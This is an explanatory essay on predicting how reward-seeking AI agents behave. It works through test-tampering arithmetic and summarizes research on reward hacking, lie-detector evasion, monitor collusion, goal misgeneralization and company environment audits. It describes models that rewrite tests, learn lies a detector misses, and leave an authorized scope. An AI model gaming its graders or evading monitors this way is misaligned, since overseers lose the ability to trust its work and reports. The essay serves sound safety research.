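An analyst can also go wrong by leaving out an option. The agent might write a converter, run the tests itself, and edit them only if they fail. This plan is worth 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.95 × (1 − d), assuming that the failed attempt doesn't make the edit harder. Even with a correct belief that d is 0.5, the total is 0.79, which beats both honest work and immediate tampering. If the check only takes the reward away, the plan beats both for any d below 1, because a failed converter would have earned nothing. With a penalty of 1, the agent still edits the tests after a failure while d is below about 0.49. An analyst who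 considered only the original two options would predict honest work and be wrong in the 40% of runs in which the converter fails.

### Reward, return or deployment

So far R has been the reward for the whole episode. An agent might instead care about the return on its current action, which counts only the rewards that follow the action and discounts later ones. The two goals lead to identical behavior when the only reward comes at the end of the episode and the discount factor γ is 1. Redwood Research describes a single final reward as standard practice for language models, so their training often gives no reason to expect one goal over the other. If γ is below 1, the return shrinks with each step before the reward arrives, so an agent that wants return has an extra reason to finish quickly.

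The two goals lead to different choices when an action can undo an earlier reward. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for an early draft and can later submit a revision that cancels that reward and earns 0.5. The episode's rewards add up to 1 if it keeps the draft and 0.5 if it submits the revision, so an agent that wants reward on the episode keeps the draft. But the return on the later action leaves out rewards the agent has already received. That return is 0.5 for submitting the revision and 0 for doing nothing, so an agent that wants return submits the revision.

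This depends on how the logging software cancels the credit. If it rewrites the old entry, the agents behave differently, as described. If it deducts 1 at the time of the revision, the return from submitting is −0.5, and both agents keep the draft. Normally an action cannot change rewards that have already arrived, so whatever maximizes the remaining rewards also maximizes the total, and the agents behave the same even when an episode has several rewards.

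Quirks in the training algorithm can shift the target further. Some algorithms limit how much one update can change the probability of an action, typically to about 20%. Beyond that limit, a higher return doesn't strengthen the action any more. Redwood Research suggests that training may then favor an agent that cares about return only up to a point. If such an agent places no value on return above 1, it will choose a certain return of 1 over an even chance of 3 or 0. An agent that wants as much return as possible will take the gamble, because it averages 1.5.

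Another common algorithm, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task and strengthens those that score above the group's average. An agent trained this way might want to beat the other attempts. If it can't affect them, this makes no difference to its choices, since subtracting a fixed average from every option's score doesn't change which option is best. But if the attempts share a file system, it may have a reason to sabotage the others.

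Predicting an agent that wants influence in deployment requires calculating its chance of release instead of its expected reward. Suppose the company releases the coding agent only if it passes its tests and a later audit. The agent believes that the first check catches one in ten edits to the tests and that the audit would expose half of the rest. Tampering still brings an expected reward of 0.855, but it gives only a 0.43 chance of release, compared with 0.60 for honest work. This agent therefore writes the converter, while a reward-seeker edits the tests. If the audit exposed less than about 30% of the remaining edits, both would tamper.

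The analyst also has to decide how far ahead such an agent looks. Redwood Research expects it to care about influence over roughly the period in which developers select between models, perhaps until the next choice of model or the end of the current deployment. An agent that cared about influence over decades would be closer to a schemer.

### Where the agent thinks the episode ends

The audit can also change what an ordinary reward-seeker does. If the agent thinks its episode ends when the tests run, an audit a week later doesn't affect its decision, and tampering is worth 0.855. If it thinks the reward isn't final until the audit is finished, and that exposure would reduce the reward to 0, tampering is worth 0.43 and honest work is worth more. So d in the formula includes only detection that happens in time to affect the reward. A developer who relies on later audits may not deter the agent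 from tampering.

A longer episode can also make misbehavior more attractive, because it gives the agent time to benefit from preparation. For example, an agent might be able to spend its first task planting a script that quietly alters the tests on every later task. It would give up the 0.60 it could expect from honest work on the first task, but gain 0.255 on each later one (0.855 instead of 0.60). The plan yields more total reward if the episode includes at least three later tasks. An agent that expects a separate reward for each task would never start it. In a long enough episode, the agent may even be able to seize control of the reward process itself.

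Separate rewards can produce behavior that looks inconsistent. Suppose developers train a model to confess to cheating by rewarding truthful confessions separately, without changing the reward for the original task. A reward-seeker may cheat on the task and then readily admit it, because each choice earns the most reward in its own episode. The confession therefore isn't a sign of regret or a change in motive.

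The same reasoning applies when a company uses one copy of a model to monitor another. Redwood Research expects a monitor that cares only about its own episode's reward to report the other copy's misbehavior, since it gains nothing by protecting that copy and risks a low reward if developers find out. This forecast fails once the misbehavior is too subtle for developers to recognize even on careful inspection, because the monitor would no longer expect a reward for reporting it. The forecast might also fail if the monitored copy persuades the monitor to expect a reward from it later.

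An analyst can read the boundaries of an episode from the training code, but the agent has to infer them. It may have trained on short tasks and now face a project lasting weeks, with no indication of which actions will be rewarded together. Until the analyst knows where the agent thinks an episode begins and ends, the analyst should run the calculation for each plausible episode length and see whether the forecast changes.

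### What the reward function leaves open

Even with all four inputs settled, there may be no single best action. Thousands of programs would pass the twenty date tests, and each earns a reward of 1. The formula predicts that the agent will submit one of them if it can, but not which one. If an undetectable edit to the tests were also certain to pass, it would tie with all of these programs. The agent's habits or other motives then determine which option it chooses. For the same reason, the formula can't predict any consequence that the grader ignores, such as whether the program deletes a user's files as it runs.

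When two actions would otherwise earn the same reward, a small difference can decide which one the agent takes. If the agent believes there is even a tiny chance that a reviewer will mark down untidy code, it will prefer tidy code. An analyst who overlooked the reviewer would still predict the reward almost perfectly, but would not know why the code was tidy.

Different reward functions can also share the same best policy, a policy being a rule for choosing an action in every situation. The standard example is potential-based shaping. Designers choose a number Φ(s) for every state s and pay the agent for changes in it:

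R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the state that follows action a. Over a whole episode, each Φ added at one step is subtracted at the next. If Φ is 0 at the end, only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. The agent's behavior doesn't affect that amount, so every policy keeps its rank. The return that follows a single action also shifts by an amount that doesn't depend on that action.

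For the coding agent, suppose γ is 1 and Φ is 0.05 times the number of tests its code currently passes. Going from twelve passing tests to fifteen earns 0.15, and breaking those three tests loses 0.15. When the agent submits its work, the system subtracts any remaining partial credit. These small rewards may help the agent learn faster, but a reward-seeker that understood the rule would behave exactly as it would without them. An analyst who saw only the small rewards might wrongly expect it to chase partial credit.

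Removing the deductions from a reward function can completely change the best policy. An agent that earns 0.05 whenever a test starts passing, and loses nothing when one stops, could break and repair the same test forever. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, observed a similar loop in agents learning to move around a small grid. The agents received a fixed bonus for events such as picking up an object, with no limit on repeats. In all 20 training runs they exploited this bonus, picking things up about 297 times per episode.

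Two reward functions can also favor the same action now but different actions once the agent's beliefs change. If the coding agent believes the detection rate d is 0.1, it prefers tampering whether or not there is a penalty of 1, since tampering is worth 0.855 without the penalty and 0.755 with it. If it then learns that d is 0.25, tampering is still the best choice without the penalty, at 0.71, but the penalty lowers its value to 0.46 and makes honest work better. Watching the agent before it learned this would not have revealed which reward function it was responding to.

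### Penalties that apply only to detected lies

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that penalizing dishonesty eventually teaches an agent to avoid detection. His argument applies to reward functions that depend only on the agent's visible behavior and its effects on the world, which he thinks includes almost all reward functions in use. Such a function can penalize a lie only if the grader detects it, and an undetected lie earns the same reward as a believable answer. Training therefore rewards "don't get caught lying" every time but rewards "don't lie" inconsistently, so Byrnes expects the agent to end up with the first motive.

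For an agent that already seeks reward, this follows from the formula. The penalty counts only in proportion to d, so no penalty, however severe, will deter the agent from a lie it is certain will go unnoticed. But Byrnes makes the larger claim that training of this sort would eventually create such a motive in agents that didn't start with it, and that those agents would then pretend to cooperate while looking for chances to do serious harm. Most of the objections concern this larger claim.

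Byrnes argues that an agent often penalized for misbehaving, even on opportunities that developers stage, would learn which attempts fail rather than come to dislike misbehaving. He compares it to a prisoner who has failed to escape several times but will still leave if the guards disappear. In the formula, each penalty raises the agent's estimate of d for that kind of opportunity and leaves R unchanged. This argument is persuasive for an agent that already wants reward, but less so for one whose motives are still forming. Turner's account of training suggests that an update can change what such an agent wants as well as what it expects.

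Byrnes argues that reinforcement learning handles exceptions well, so an agent can learn to "follow the rules unless nobody will notice". An agent playing Pac-Man, for example, can learn to avoid the ghosts except when they turn blue. Byrnes is answering another objection, that training should prefer "follow the rules" because it is simpler. Simplicity would decide between the two rules only if they always earned the same reward, and they earn different rewards whenever a violation goes undetected.

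Critics also point out that a grader doesn't have to be perfect, only good enough that the agent can't exploit it systematically. Byrnes replies that the argument is about what the agent would do if it were confident of escaping detection, whether or not it ever becomes that confident. That answers the objection as it applies to the agent's motives, but the critics have a good point about forecasting its behavior. If the agent believes that d is above the threshold for every form of tampering it can think of, the calculation predicts honest work.

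The remaining dispute is about how much the length of an episode matters. A secret plan helps a reward-seeker only if it works before the reward arrives, and rewards now usually cover short stretches of work. Some expect those stretches to grow to a year or more as companies train agents on longer jobs. Byrnes doubts that the length matters much for future systems that plan using a model of the world, citing the example of a ten-year-old pursuing a thirty-year career plan. An agent like that might well be dangerous, but it would not be seeking reward on the episode, so an analyst could not forecast its behavior by adding up the episode's rewards.

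Cundy and Gleave (2025) quantified part of this argument with an experiment in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. They trained a lie detector on a small share of these and used it to help label the rest. An undetected lie was worth 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. They trained a reward model on the resulting preferences, then used it to train a small Llama language model with GRPO. The detector used the original model's activations, so the model in training could influence it only through the words it wrote.

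If every lie had the same chance d of detection, lying would be worth 2 − 3d, which is better than telling the truth only when d is below one third. The detector caught 57% of the lies in the dataset, and at that rate lying would be worth 0.29, so an analyst would expect the model to be honest. But 93% of the trained model's answers were lies. It had learned to write lies that the detector missed, and for those lies d was close to 0. The analyst would be wrong to use the average detection rate for an agent that can choose which lies to tell.

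When the detector caught 95% of lies, the forecast from the best policy was wrong in the opposite direction. An undetected lie was still worth twice as much as the truth, and the best policy was still to tell lies that the detector missed, yet only 8% of the model's answers were lies. Cundy and Gleave think the reward model had too few undetected lies to learn from. Lying became the norm only when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies.

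Other parts of the training process mattered too. GRPO deducts reward when the model drifts from its starting point, and a stronger deduction pushed lying towards zero even with a detector that caught about 70% of lies. An analyst who leaves out this deduction calculates the best policy for the wrong quantity. Cundy and Gleave also tried DPO, which trains the model on fixed pairs of answers instead of letting it try out its own. With a detector that caught 82% of lies, a model trained this way lied in 15% of its answers. They generally found that DPO gave the model much less opportunity to learn what the detector missed.

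This study used one dataset with simulated labelers, and it didn't investigate why the models behaved as they did. It supports the part of Byrnes's argument that says training can reward evasion, but it also shows that training may not find evasion even when evasion would be rewarded. An analyst estimating d should also check which kind of lies the detector's reported accuracy refers to. *Did you lie?* (2026), an evaluation of lie detectors, reports that detectors can do substantially worse on lies that researchers have trained into models than on lies that models tell on instruction.

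### When training misses the best policy

In a much simpler setting, Metoyer could calculate almost exactly how much the best strategies would earn, and trained agents still failed to find them. In the main task, a grid world called DoorKey, an agent picks up a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal. Reaching the goal earns a reward of up to 1, which shrinks the longer the agent takes. The agent also has three artificial needs, which it can relieve by seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows over time. The total drive D is the sum of the squares of the needs, so it starts at 0.75. At each step, the agent also earns the amount by which D falls.

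In some runs, the agent also had a free action that reset all three needs to zero. Pressing it at the start earns 0.75 at once. But the rewards for relief cancel out over an episode, much as they do in potential-based shaping:

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D₍T−1₎ − D_T) = D₀ − D_T ≤ 0.75

Even with discounting, an episode in which the agent never reaches the goal can't earn more than 0.75, however often it presses the reset. Metoyer checked 200 layouts and on every one found a route to the goal that earns at least 1.46 and includes one or two presses of the reset. The best policy therefore presses the reset once or twice and solves the task.

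An analyst who predicted that agents would follow the best policy would have been wrong about nearly every agent that had the reset. Agents solved the task in 2 of 80 training runs with the reset and 71 of 80 without it. They solved a second task in none of 20 runs with the reset and all 20 without it. The DoorKey agents that had the reset typically earned about 0.69 to 0.72, less than half of what they could have earned by solving the task.

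These agents' choices were close to random overall, so "hooked on the reset" doesn't describe them well. An agent that chose among its seven actions at random would press the reset on 14.3% of steps. In the four versions of the experiment, trained agents typically pressed it on 6.1%, 9.6%, 18.9% and 27.0% of steps, so in two versions they pressed it less often than a random agent would. Metoyer concludes that PPO, the training algorithm, failed to learn the task, and considers this a safer summary than "PPO learns to tamper."

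Metoyer suggests a reason but hasn't tested it. An agent acting almost at random presses the reset often enough to keep its needs low, so it collects nearly all of the 0.75 without learning anything. The frequent small rewards from pressing may then make it hard for the agent to learn from the rare reward for reaching the goal.

Penalizing the reset helped more than Metoyer expected. In a simplified version of the task, the best policy stops pressing once the penalty per press exceeds about 0.011. With a penalty of 0.01, the trained agents solved the task in 3 of 20 runs, and with a penalty of 0.1 they solved it in all 20. Metoyer had predicted only 3 successes at the higher penalty, expecting the agents to keep pressing after it had stopped being worthwhile. At that penalty, the best policy was a better guide to the agents' behavior than a forecast based on their earlier failures.

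Agents without the reset could also settle into poor strategies. When their needs grew fastest, most of them learned to drop the key and pick it up over and over, which relieved one need while the others kept growing. Across the 200 layouts, these agents averaged a return of −0.94, and they did not do better than the best route to the goal on any layout. Before running some of these experiments, Metoyer devised a formula for how tempting the loop would be, but it failed to predict how often agents fell into the loop when the discount or the size of the bonus changed.

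None of these agents was a reward-seeker in the sense the forecasting argument requires. They were small networks trained from scratch, with no representation of a grader or anything like a belief about what it would reward. The experiments therefore don't contradict the claim that an agent which wants reward, and can work out how to get it, will do what it thinks earns the most. But they are a reason not to infer a trained agent's behavior directly from the reward function. A language model that understood the rules of DoorKey might see immediately that it should press once and then fetch the key. On a harder problem it could miss the best plan, as these agents did, so an analyst should also work out what the easily found strategies earn.

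The later paper *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) tests a reward that a computer search had selected because it helped agents learn. Agents trained on this reward solved DoorKey in all 20 runs without a reset and in 4 of 20 with one. By the end of training, the agents with a reset also pressed it less often than chance. Metoyer didn't repeat the check that solving the task was the best policy under the new reward, so the result is weaker evidence about the gap between the best policy and the learned one. But Metoyer had publicly registered a prediction that learning would collapse, because a press at the start would be worth 0.64, and this time the prediction was right.

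## Auditing the grader and environment before training

As the coding example showed, overlooking a single option can make a forecast wrong. To find such options in advance, an auditor searches the grader and the training environment for ways to score well without doing the intended task, ideally while there is still time to fix them.

The work can follow six steps:

1. State the intended task, including what its designers take for granted.
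2. List what the grader can observe.
3. List what matters about the task that the grader cannot observe.
4. Search for behavior that would score well but fail the task.
5. Rank these failures by how easily the agent will find them.
6. Keep a better check out of training, and compare its results with the training scores.

### Auditing a unit-test grader

The date-converting agent is supposed to convert any valid date and leave everything else on the machine alone. The script can observe whether twenty outputs match twenty answers. It cannot observe what the function does with other dates, where the code came from, or whether the test file is still the one the engineers wrote. Each of these gaps allows a failure that earns full reward:

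| Behavior that earns full reward | What the script misses | What makes it possible |
|---|---|---|
| A table of the twenty answers | Every other date | The agent can read the tests |
| A converter that goes wrong on rare dates | Dates that no test covers | Nothing special, since it can happen by accident |
| Tests rewritten to accept anything | Changes to the test file | The agent can edit the tests |
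| A finished solution copied from elsewhere | Where the code came from | Someone left a copy within reach |

Secret tests on other dates would defeat the table and expose some of the rare errors. They wouldn't help against an agent that could find and rewrite them, so the engineers should also run the tests on a machine the agent cannot reach.

The auditor should also look for correct work that the grader rejects. If the tests require a leading zero that isn't in the instructions, some correct converters will fail. That lowers the expected reward for honest work and makes every exploit relatively more attractive.

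How easily an agent finds an exploit depends on whether it looks for one. A reward-seeker that reads the test file may see the table of answers at once. An agent that never thinks about its grader has to produce the exploit by chance before training can strengthen it. Suppose this happens in one of every thousand attempts on average, and each training step uses 256 attempts. The exploit then has a 23% chance of appearing in the first step and a 92% chance of appearing within ten. With 1,024 attempts per step, it has a 64% chance of appearing in the first step.

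For the better check, the engineers could use several hundred more dates or have a person read a sample of the code. They need to keep this check out of the reward, because an agent trained on it may learn to pass it without doing the task. If the training score keeps rising while performance on the extra dates stalls, the agent has probably found something the auditor missed.

### Why exploits may remain

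An auditor might hope to finish the job by proving that the grader has no exploits. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, showed how rarely a reward function could meet that standard. They compare a true reward, which captures what the designers want, with a proxy, which the agent optimizes. They call the proxy unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. In other words, there must be no pair of policies π and π′ for which

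J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

where J is the expected return. If the agent can use any stochastic policy, meaning that it can choose actions with any probabilities, the condition holds only when one of the two reward functions is constant. The exception is the trivial case in which both rank every policy identically. A constant proxy would be useless for training, since every policy would earn the same.

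The result follows from the way expected return adds up:

J(π) = Σₛ,ₐ F_π(s, a) · R(s, a)

F_π(s, a) is how often the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less if the return is discounted. For each of the two reward functions, changing these frequencies in one particular direction raises the return fastest. Unless the two directions are the same, some small change raises one return and lowers the other, and an agent that can adjust its action probabilities freely can make that change.

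For example, suppose the coding agent can submit a perfect converter, a converter that is wrong only on leap days, or an empty file. The designers value these at 1, 0.9 and 0. The grading script tests a leap day, so it awards 1, 0 and 0. An agent that always submits the converter with the leap-day bug gets a reward of 0, although its work is worth 0.9 to the designers. If it instead submits the perfect converter half the time and an empty file the other half, its expected reward rises to 0.5, but the expected value to the designers falls to 0.5.

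The script is hackable by this definition, although nobody has tricked it and the best policy is still to submit the perfect converter every time. The theorem means that a rising score doesn't guarantee better work, but it doesn't imply that a reward-seeker will misbehave under every imperfect grader.

Skalse and colleagues also found that non-trivial unhackable pairs always exist when the agent is limited to deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state, or to a finite set of stochastic ones. For example, if the agent must commit to one of the three submissions, the script never rewards a worse one more than a better one. An auditor who checks a list of behaviors is checking a finite set of policies. But a language model's word choices are probabilistic, and training can lead it to behavior that isn't on the list. The auditor would also need the true reward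 to prove that the proxy is unhackable, and designers who could write that reward down would have less need for a proxy.

Laidlaw and colleagues later proposed a definition closer to what a forecaster needs. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) explains that the definition covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, which could be the model before training. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it has a lower true return than the reference policy. The script in the example passes, because maximizing its reward produces a perfect converter. It might fail if the agent could also rewrite the tests, and did so more reliably than it could write a perfect converter. The auditor can't be sure without knowing the highest-scoring policy, which is what the audit is meant to find.

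An auditor who inspects 300 randomly chosen successful attempts and finds no exploit can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% of such attempts contain one, assuming the auditor would recognize every exploit. A large training run can include many millions of attempts, so even a rate below 1% could mean thousands of exploits.

### How companies screen their environments

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on two language models, describes an audit that continued through several rounds of repair. In many of the training tasks, the model has to fix a bug in a real software project, and the reward depends on tests. The bugs usually have published fixes, and models had repeatedly earned the reward by finding a published fix instead of working one out themselves.

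Before training, Xiaomi checked that the relevant tests failed on the original code, passed with the known fix, and gave the same results over eight runs. A coding agent then attempted each task four times. An auditing agent worked out what a correct solution required, judged the four attempts against that, and compared its judgments with the rewards. A rewarded attempt that it judged wrong suggested the tests were too weak, and an unrewarded attempt that it judged correct suggested they were too strict.

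Four attempts are too few to find rare exploits reliably. If an agent uses an exploit in one attempt out of a hundred, the chance of seeing it in four attempts at a given task is about 4%. Xiaomi therefore also ran a "hack agent" whose job was to cheat. It tried exploits known from earlier experiments and searched for new ones. It found many that the company had not seen in training. Engineers removed leaked material, restricted access and ran the agent again, which repeatedly exposed further weaknesses. They stopped when it could no longer find a successful exploit in any environment.

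The clean final round is limited evidence that no exploits remained, because the repairs targeted those the hack agent had found. A different agent might find others, and so might the model in training as it became more capable. Xiaomi allowed for this by auditing attempts throughout training and using the findings to repair the environments further.

The company also gave zero reward to hacks that its grading agent confirmed. With this correction, confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of logged attempts throughout training for both models. At about 25,000 attempts per step, 2% would be about 500. The low, stable share suggests that the kinds of hacking the company could recognize did not become widespread. We can't tell from this figure how much hacking the checks missed, or how much of the success came from cleaning the environments rather than from removing the reward.

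The count may also cover only some kinds of exploit. The grading agent removed the reward when it had evidence that an attempt depended on an external or leaked answer. Separate audits found that, under pressure to pass tests, models trained without this agent increasingly suppressed errors, loosened validation and changed settings specific to the evaluation. An analyst who knew that the tests ignored maintainability could have predicted that such shortcuts would survive, but might not find them in a count of leaked answers.

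Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a stricter selection of tasks. The company, which develops open-weight models, collected several million candidate tasks and kept nearly one million. For software tasks, a judging model listed the requirements it could infer from the instructions and starting code before seeing the hidden tests. It then checked whether the tests enforced each requirement and tried to write an incomplete solution that would pass. The judge could use only information that the agent would have in training, so the agent could also discover the gaps the judge demonstrated. Another judge looked for reasonable solutions that the tests would reject.

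For tasks done in a computer terminal, Reflection required that a reference solution earn full reward in all five attempts and that a script that did nothing earn zero every time. An adversarial agent with a list of known kinds of reward hack then tried to earn full reward for inadequate work. The company discarded every task on which the agent succeeded.

Reflection also graded each software solution in a separate environment, so that changes the agent made to its own machine didn't carry over to the tests. In many of its synthetic terminal tasks, the agent and the grader originally shared an environment. The company separated them after finding that sharing generally protected poorly against hacking.

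This large audit before training still left exploits in place. During training, another judge looked for reward hacking in software and terminal solutions that had passed their tests, and a flagged solution earned the same reward as a failed attempt of equal length. Reflection had to update the judge's criteria as the model discovered new hacks, and it removed tasks where it found them. The company could respond to a new hack only after the judge detected it.

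At both companies, a detected hack earned about as much reward as an honest failure. Based on expected reward, a reward-seeker that still hacks would do so mainly on tasks where honest work rarely succeeds, unless detected hacks are penalized further.

Results from Gray Swan, an outside tester, fit this expectation. Gray Swan gave the finished Beam model tasks that the model could complete honestly or by crossing a stated line. In a security exercise that the model could solve within its authorized scope, it stayed within scope in all five attempts. When it could finish only by leaving that scope, it did so in four out of five. With so few attempts, the rates of leaving scope are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 99% for four out of five, and up to 52% for none out of five. These tests are more independent than the company's own checks, but they measured the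 finished model's behavior and don't show how many exploits remained in its training environments.

### Counting hacks when the exploit is known

Researchers can measure hacking more accurately if they build the loophole themselves. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, did this in three environments with Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. In the main one, the model solves programming problems and can earn full reward by substituting its own tests for the real ones. The researchers also ran the real tests, which let them sort the answers into five categories. The rewards below assume that the code compiles:

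| Category | Tries to replace the tests | Passes the real tests | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | No | Yes | 3.5 |
| Incorrect | No | No | 0.5 |
| Reward hacking | Yes | No | 3.5 |
| Attempted hacking | Yes, but fails its own tests | No | 0.5 |
| Correct, with attempted hacking | Yes | Yes | 3.5 |

A correct answer and a successful hack earn the same reward, so an analyst could not tell them apart from the scores alone. A correct answer with replaced tests is harder to interpret. The model might replace tests out of habit, or it might do so to secure the reward when it has low confidence in its solution. These explanations lead to different forecasts for tasks the model can solve with high confidence.

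Problem difficulty had a large effect on hacking. Before training, the model solved about 20% of the hard problems and 49% of the easier ones. With no monitor to detect and discourage hacking, all ten training runs on the hard problems ended in hacking, compared with six out of ten on the easier problems. Hacking also took hold about 70 steps later on the easier problems. Doubling the length of the easier runs changed the results only slightly, so the lower rate was probably not just due to hacking starting later. The expected-reward calculation also predicts more hacking on harder problems.

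In the medical environment, a correct answer earned 1, agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis earned 0.5, and any other wrong answer earned nothing. Training increased the mistaken agreement, which earned less than a correct answer but more than other wrong answers. An auditor who looked only for failures that earned full reward would have missed this one.

Wong and colleagues also tested monitors that penalized suspected hacks. One simulated monitor was 90% accurate, with random errors. Under that monitor, a hack was worth 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average. An honest attempt was worth about 1.25, assuming a 35% chance of success and a penalty for 10% of honest attempts. By the same arithmetic, hacking would be worth more than honest attempts if accuracy fell below about 83%.

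Realistic monitors did worse than simulated ones of similar accuracy. Their errors, like those of Cundy and Gleave's lie detector, followed patterns that the model learned to exploit, so their accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well they would work. Better-designed monitors reduced hacking considerably in some environments, but Wong and colleagues conclude that no intervention eliminated it without affecting performance.

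Their counts are more complete than a company's count of confirmed hacks, because they knew the loophole and could reliably label its use. They also published their code and environments, so other groups can check the results. But they tested only one small model, which did not reason before answering. Larger models on varied tasks may find exploits that no researcher has thought to label.

### Predicting when an exploit will take over

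Developers who find an exploit but can't close it before training may want to know how long they can train before the model uses it most of the time. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict this in *SimHack*. They define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts are hacks.

They collected 325 training runs on programming problems, using two Qwen models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. The runs covered 33 training recipes and included more than 19 million attempts. A recipe specifies the starting model, the problems and their order, and settings such as the learning rate and the number of attempts at each problem. In 305 runs, the model could replace the tests, much as in the study by Wong and colleagues. In the other 20, it could earn full reward by writing code that worked only for the examples shown in the problem.

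For this second loophole, an answer counted as a hack only if it passed every visible example and failed every other test, which kept honest but faulty attempts out of the count. For the test-replacement loophole, Deng and colleagues counted a correct solution as a hack if the model had also supplied weakened tests. Wong and colleagues put such answers in a separate category, so the two groups could report different hacking rates for the same answers.

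SimHack, their simulator, does not reproduce the neural network. For each problem, it stores the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else. At each simulated step, it draws a batch of attempts from these probabilities and then updates them. In simplified form, the update is

Sₜ₊₁ ∝ α(Bₜ) ⊙ Sₜ + β(Bₜ)

Sₜ holds the probabilities for all the problems at step t, Bₜ is the batch of attempts, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The α term strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, while the β term adds new ones, including on problems outside the batch. A rewarded hack on one problem can therefore make hacking more likely on another. After fitting both terms to a few completed runs, the researchers can simulate other recipes on the same set of problems using sample answers from the starting model, without further training.

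In the main test, they fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model under one recipe and used it to predict eight recipes for the larger model. They trained the larger model ten times under each recipe to check the predictions. For comparison, they also used five of those real runs to predict the other five:

| Measure | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
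| Loss on the early-onset estimate | 7.9% | 8.3% |
| Rank correlation between recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |

A rank correlation of 1 means the method put the recipes in the right order. The early-onset estimate is the step by which hacking has taken over in a fifth of runs, and the loss is larger when the estimate is too late than when it is too early. A cautious developer would care most about this estimate, and the simulator's was barely better than the one from five real runs.

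The simulator's 11.3% average error includes one recipe with a low learning rate, for which both methods had no error. That may be because hacking never took over under that recipe, in which case the researchers record the final step as the onset. Without that recipe, the average error is about 12.9% for the simulator and 26.9% for the other method. The simulator also required fairly little compute. The ten small runs used about as much as three runs of the larger model, and the researchers could reuse the fitted simulator for many recipes.

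Knowing the loophole and how often the model used it before training was not enough to predict the onset. In some comparisons, a model that hacked more at the start took much longer to reach the threshold. The same starting model could also reach it at very different times if the researchers changed the order of the problems, the number of attempts or the learning rate, and runs with the same recipe still varied by chance.

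This complicates the ranking step of an audit. In the environment with visible examples, faulty programs that happened to pass the examples were fairly common at first, while programs written specifically to produce the example answers were much rarer but eventually dominated. An auditor who ranked failures by how often the untrained model produced them would have put these two in the wrong order. The simulator can help by estimating which problems are most likely to spread hacking to other problems.

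Deng and colleagues also used it to choose four new problem orders, then tested them in real training. On average, hacking began to dominate 96.6% later than under four simpler orders. Before that point, the model also solved slightly more problems honestly. Some of the simpler orders might be expected to do badly, such as starting with the problems the model hacked most, so the improvement over a sensible default may be smaller.

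Hacking began earlier when training started with easy problems than under many other orders. Wong and colleagues found that easier problems reduce hacking, but they replaced hard problems with easier ones, whereas an easy-first order leaves the hard problems for later. Deng and colleagues suggest that correct answers become rare once the hard problems arrive, which leaves less competition for a hack the model has already discovered.

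The simulator makes these predictions without information about the model's motive, so developers can use it when they don't know the motive. It makes the same predictions for a reward-seeker and an agent that habitually replaces tests if both produce the same attempts and respond to training in the same way. Its accuracy therefore isn't evidence that the models were reward-seekers. It also can only predict hacks that a detector can label.

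Knowing the motive would help more if the grader changed. A reward-seeker that learned it could no longer replace the tests should immediately stop trying, but SimHack would still use the old probabilities until someone sampled the model again.

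## Trying the same forecast on an agent with an unknown goal

Deng and colleagues could predict hacking without knowing the model's motive because the tasks and the grader stayed the same. When these change and the agent doesn't want reward, the analyst has to infer the agent's goal from the old reward function, the training record and past behavior.

### Running past the coin

The standard case is an agent that learned to run right instead of collecting a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained it on CoinRun, a video game with program-generated levels. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and reaching it ended the episode. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged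 enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

An analyst who reads this reward function predicts that the agent will go to the coin wherever it is, as a reward-seeker that knew the rule would. For this agent, the forecast is right in the training levels but often wrong in the new ones. The reward function does narrow down the goal, since an agent that wanted to stay near the start could not have scored well. But "get the coin", "go right" and "reach the wall" all earned the full 10 in training, so the analyst can't tell which goal the agent has by reading the rule more carefully.

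Langosco and colleagues separated two of these goals by letting the agent pass through the end wall. If its goal was to reach the wall, it should have stopped there or come back. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. This is strong evidence that the wall was not its goal. It doesn't quite establish that the goal was to go right, because the agent always began on the left and its goal may have been to get as far as possible from its starting point.

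The training algorithm uses a critic, an internal component that estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimates were highest when the agent stood just to the left of the wall, and they did not clearly depend on whether a coin was visible. An analyst who inferred the agent's goal from these estimates would have expected it to stop at the wall, and would have been wrong all 114 times.

Counting successes can also mislead. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava, not because it had any interest in coins.

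The analyst can learn more from what varied during training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. In both cases, running to the far end no longer always earned the reward.

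An agent trained to find a piece of cheese in a maze needed much more variation. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agent learned to go to the corner. When Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear in a larger region around the corner, the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. So the analyst needs to check how often and how far the reward and its substitute diverged in training, not just whether they did. The amount of divergence needed differs from task to task.

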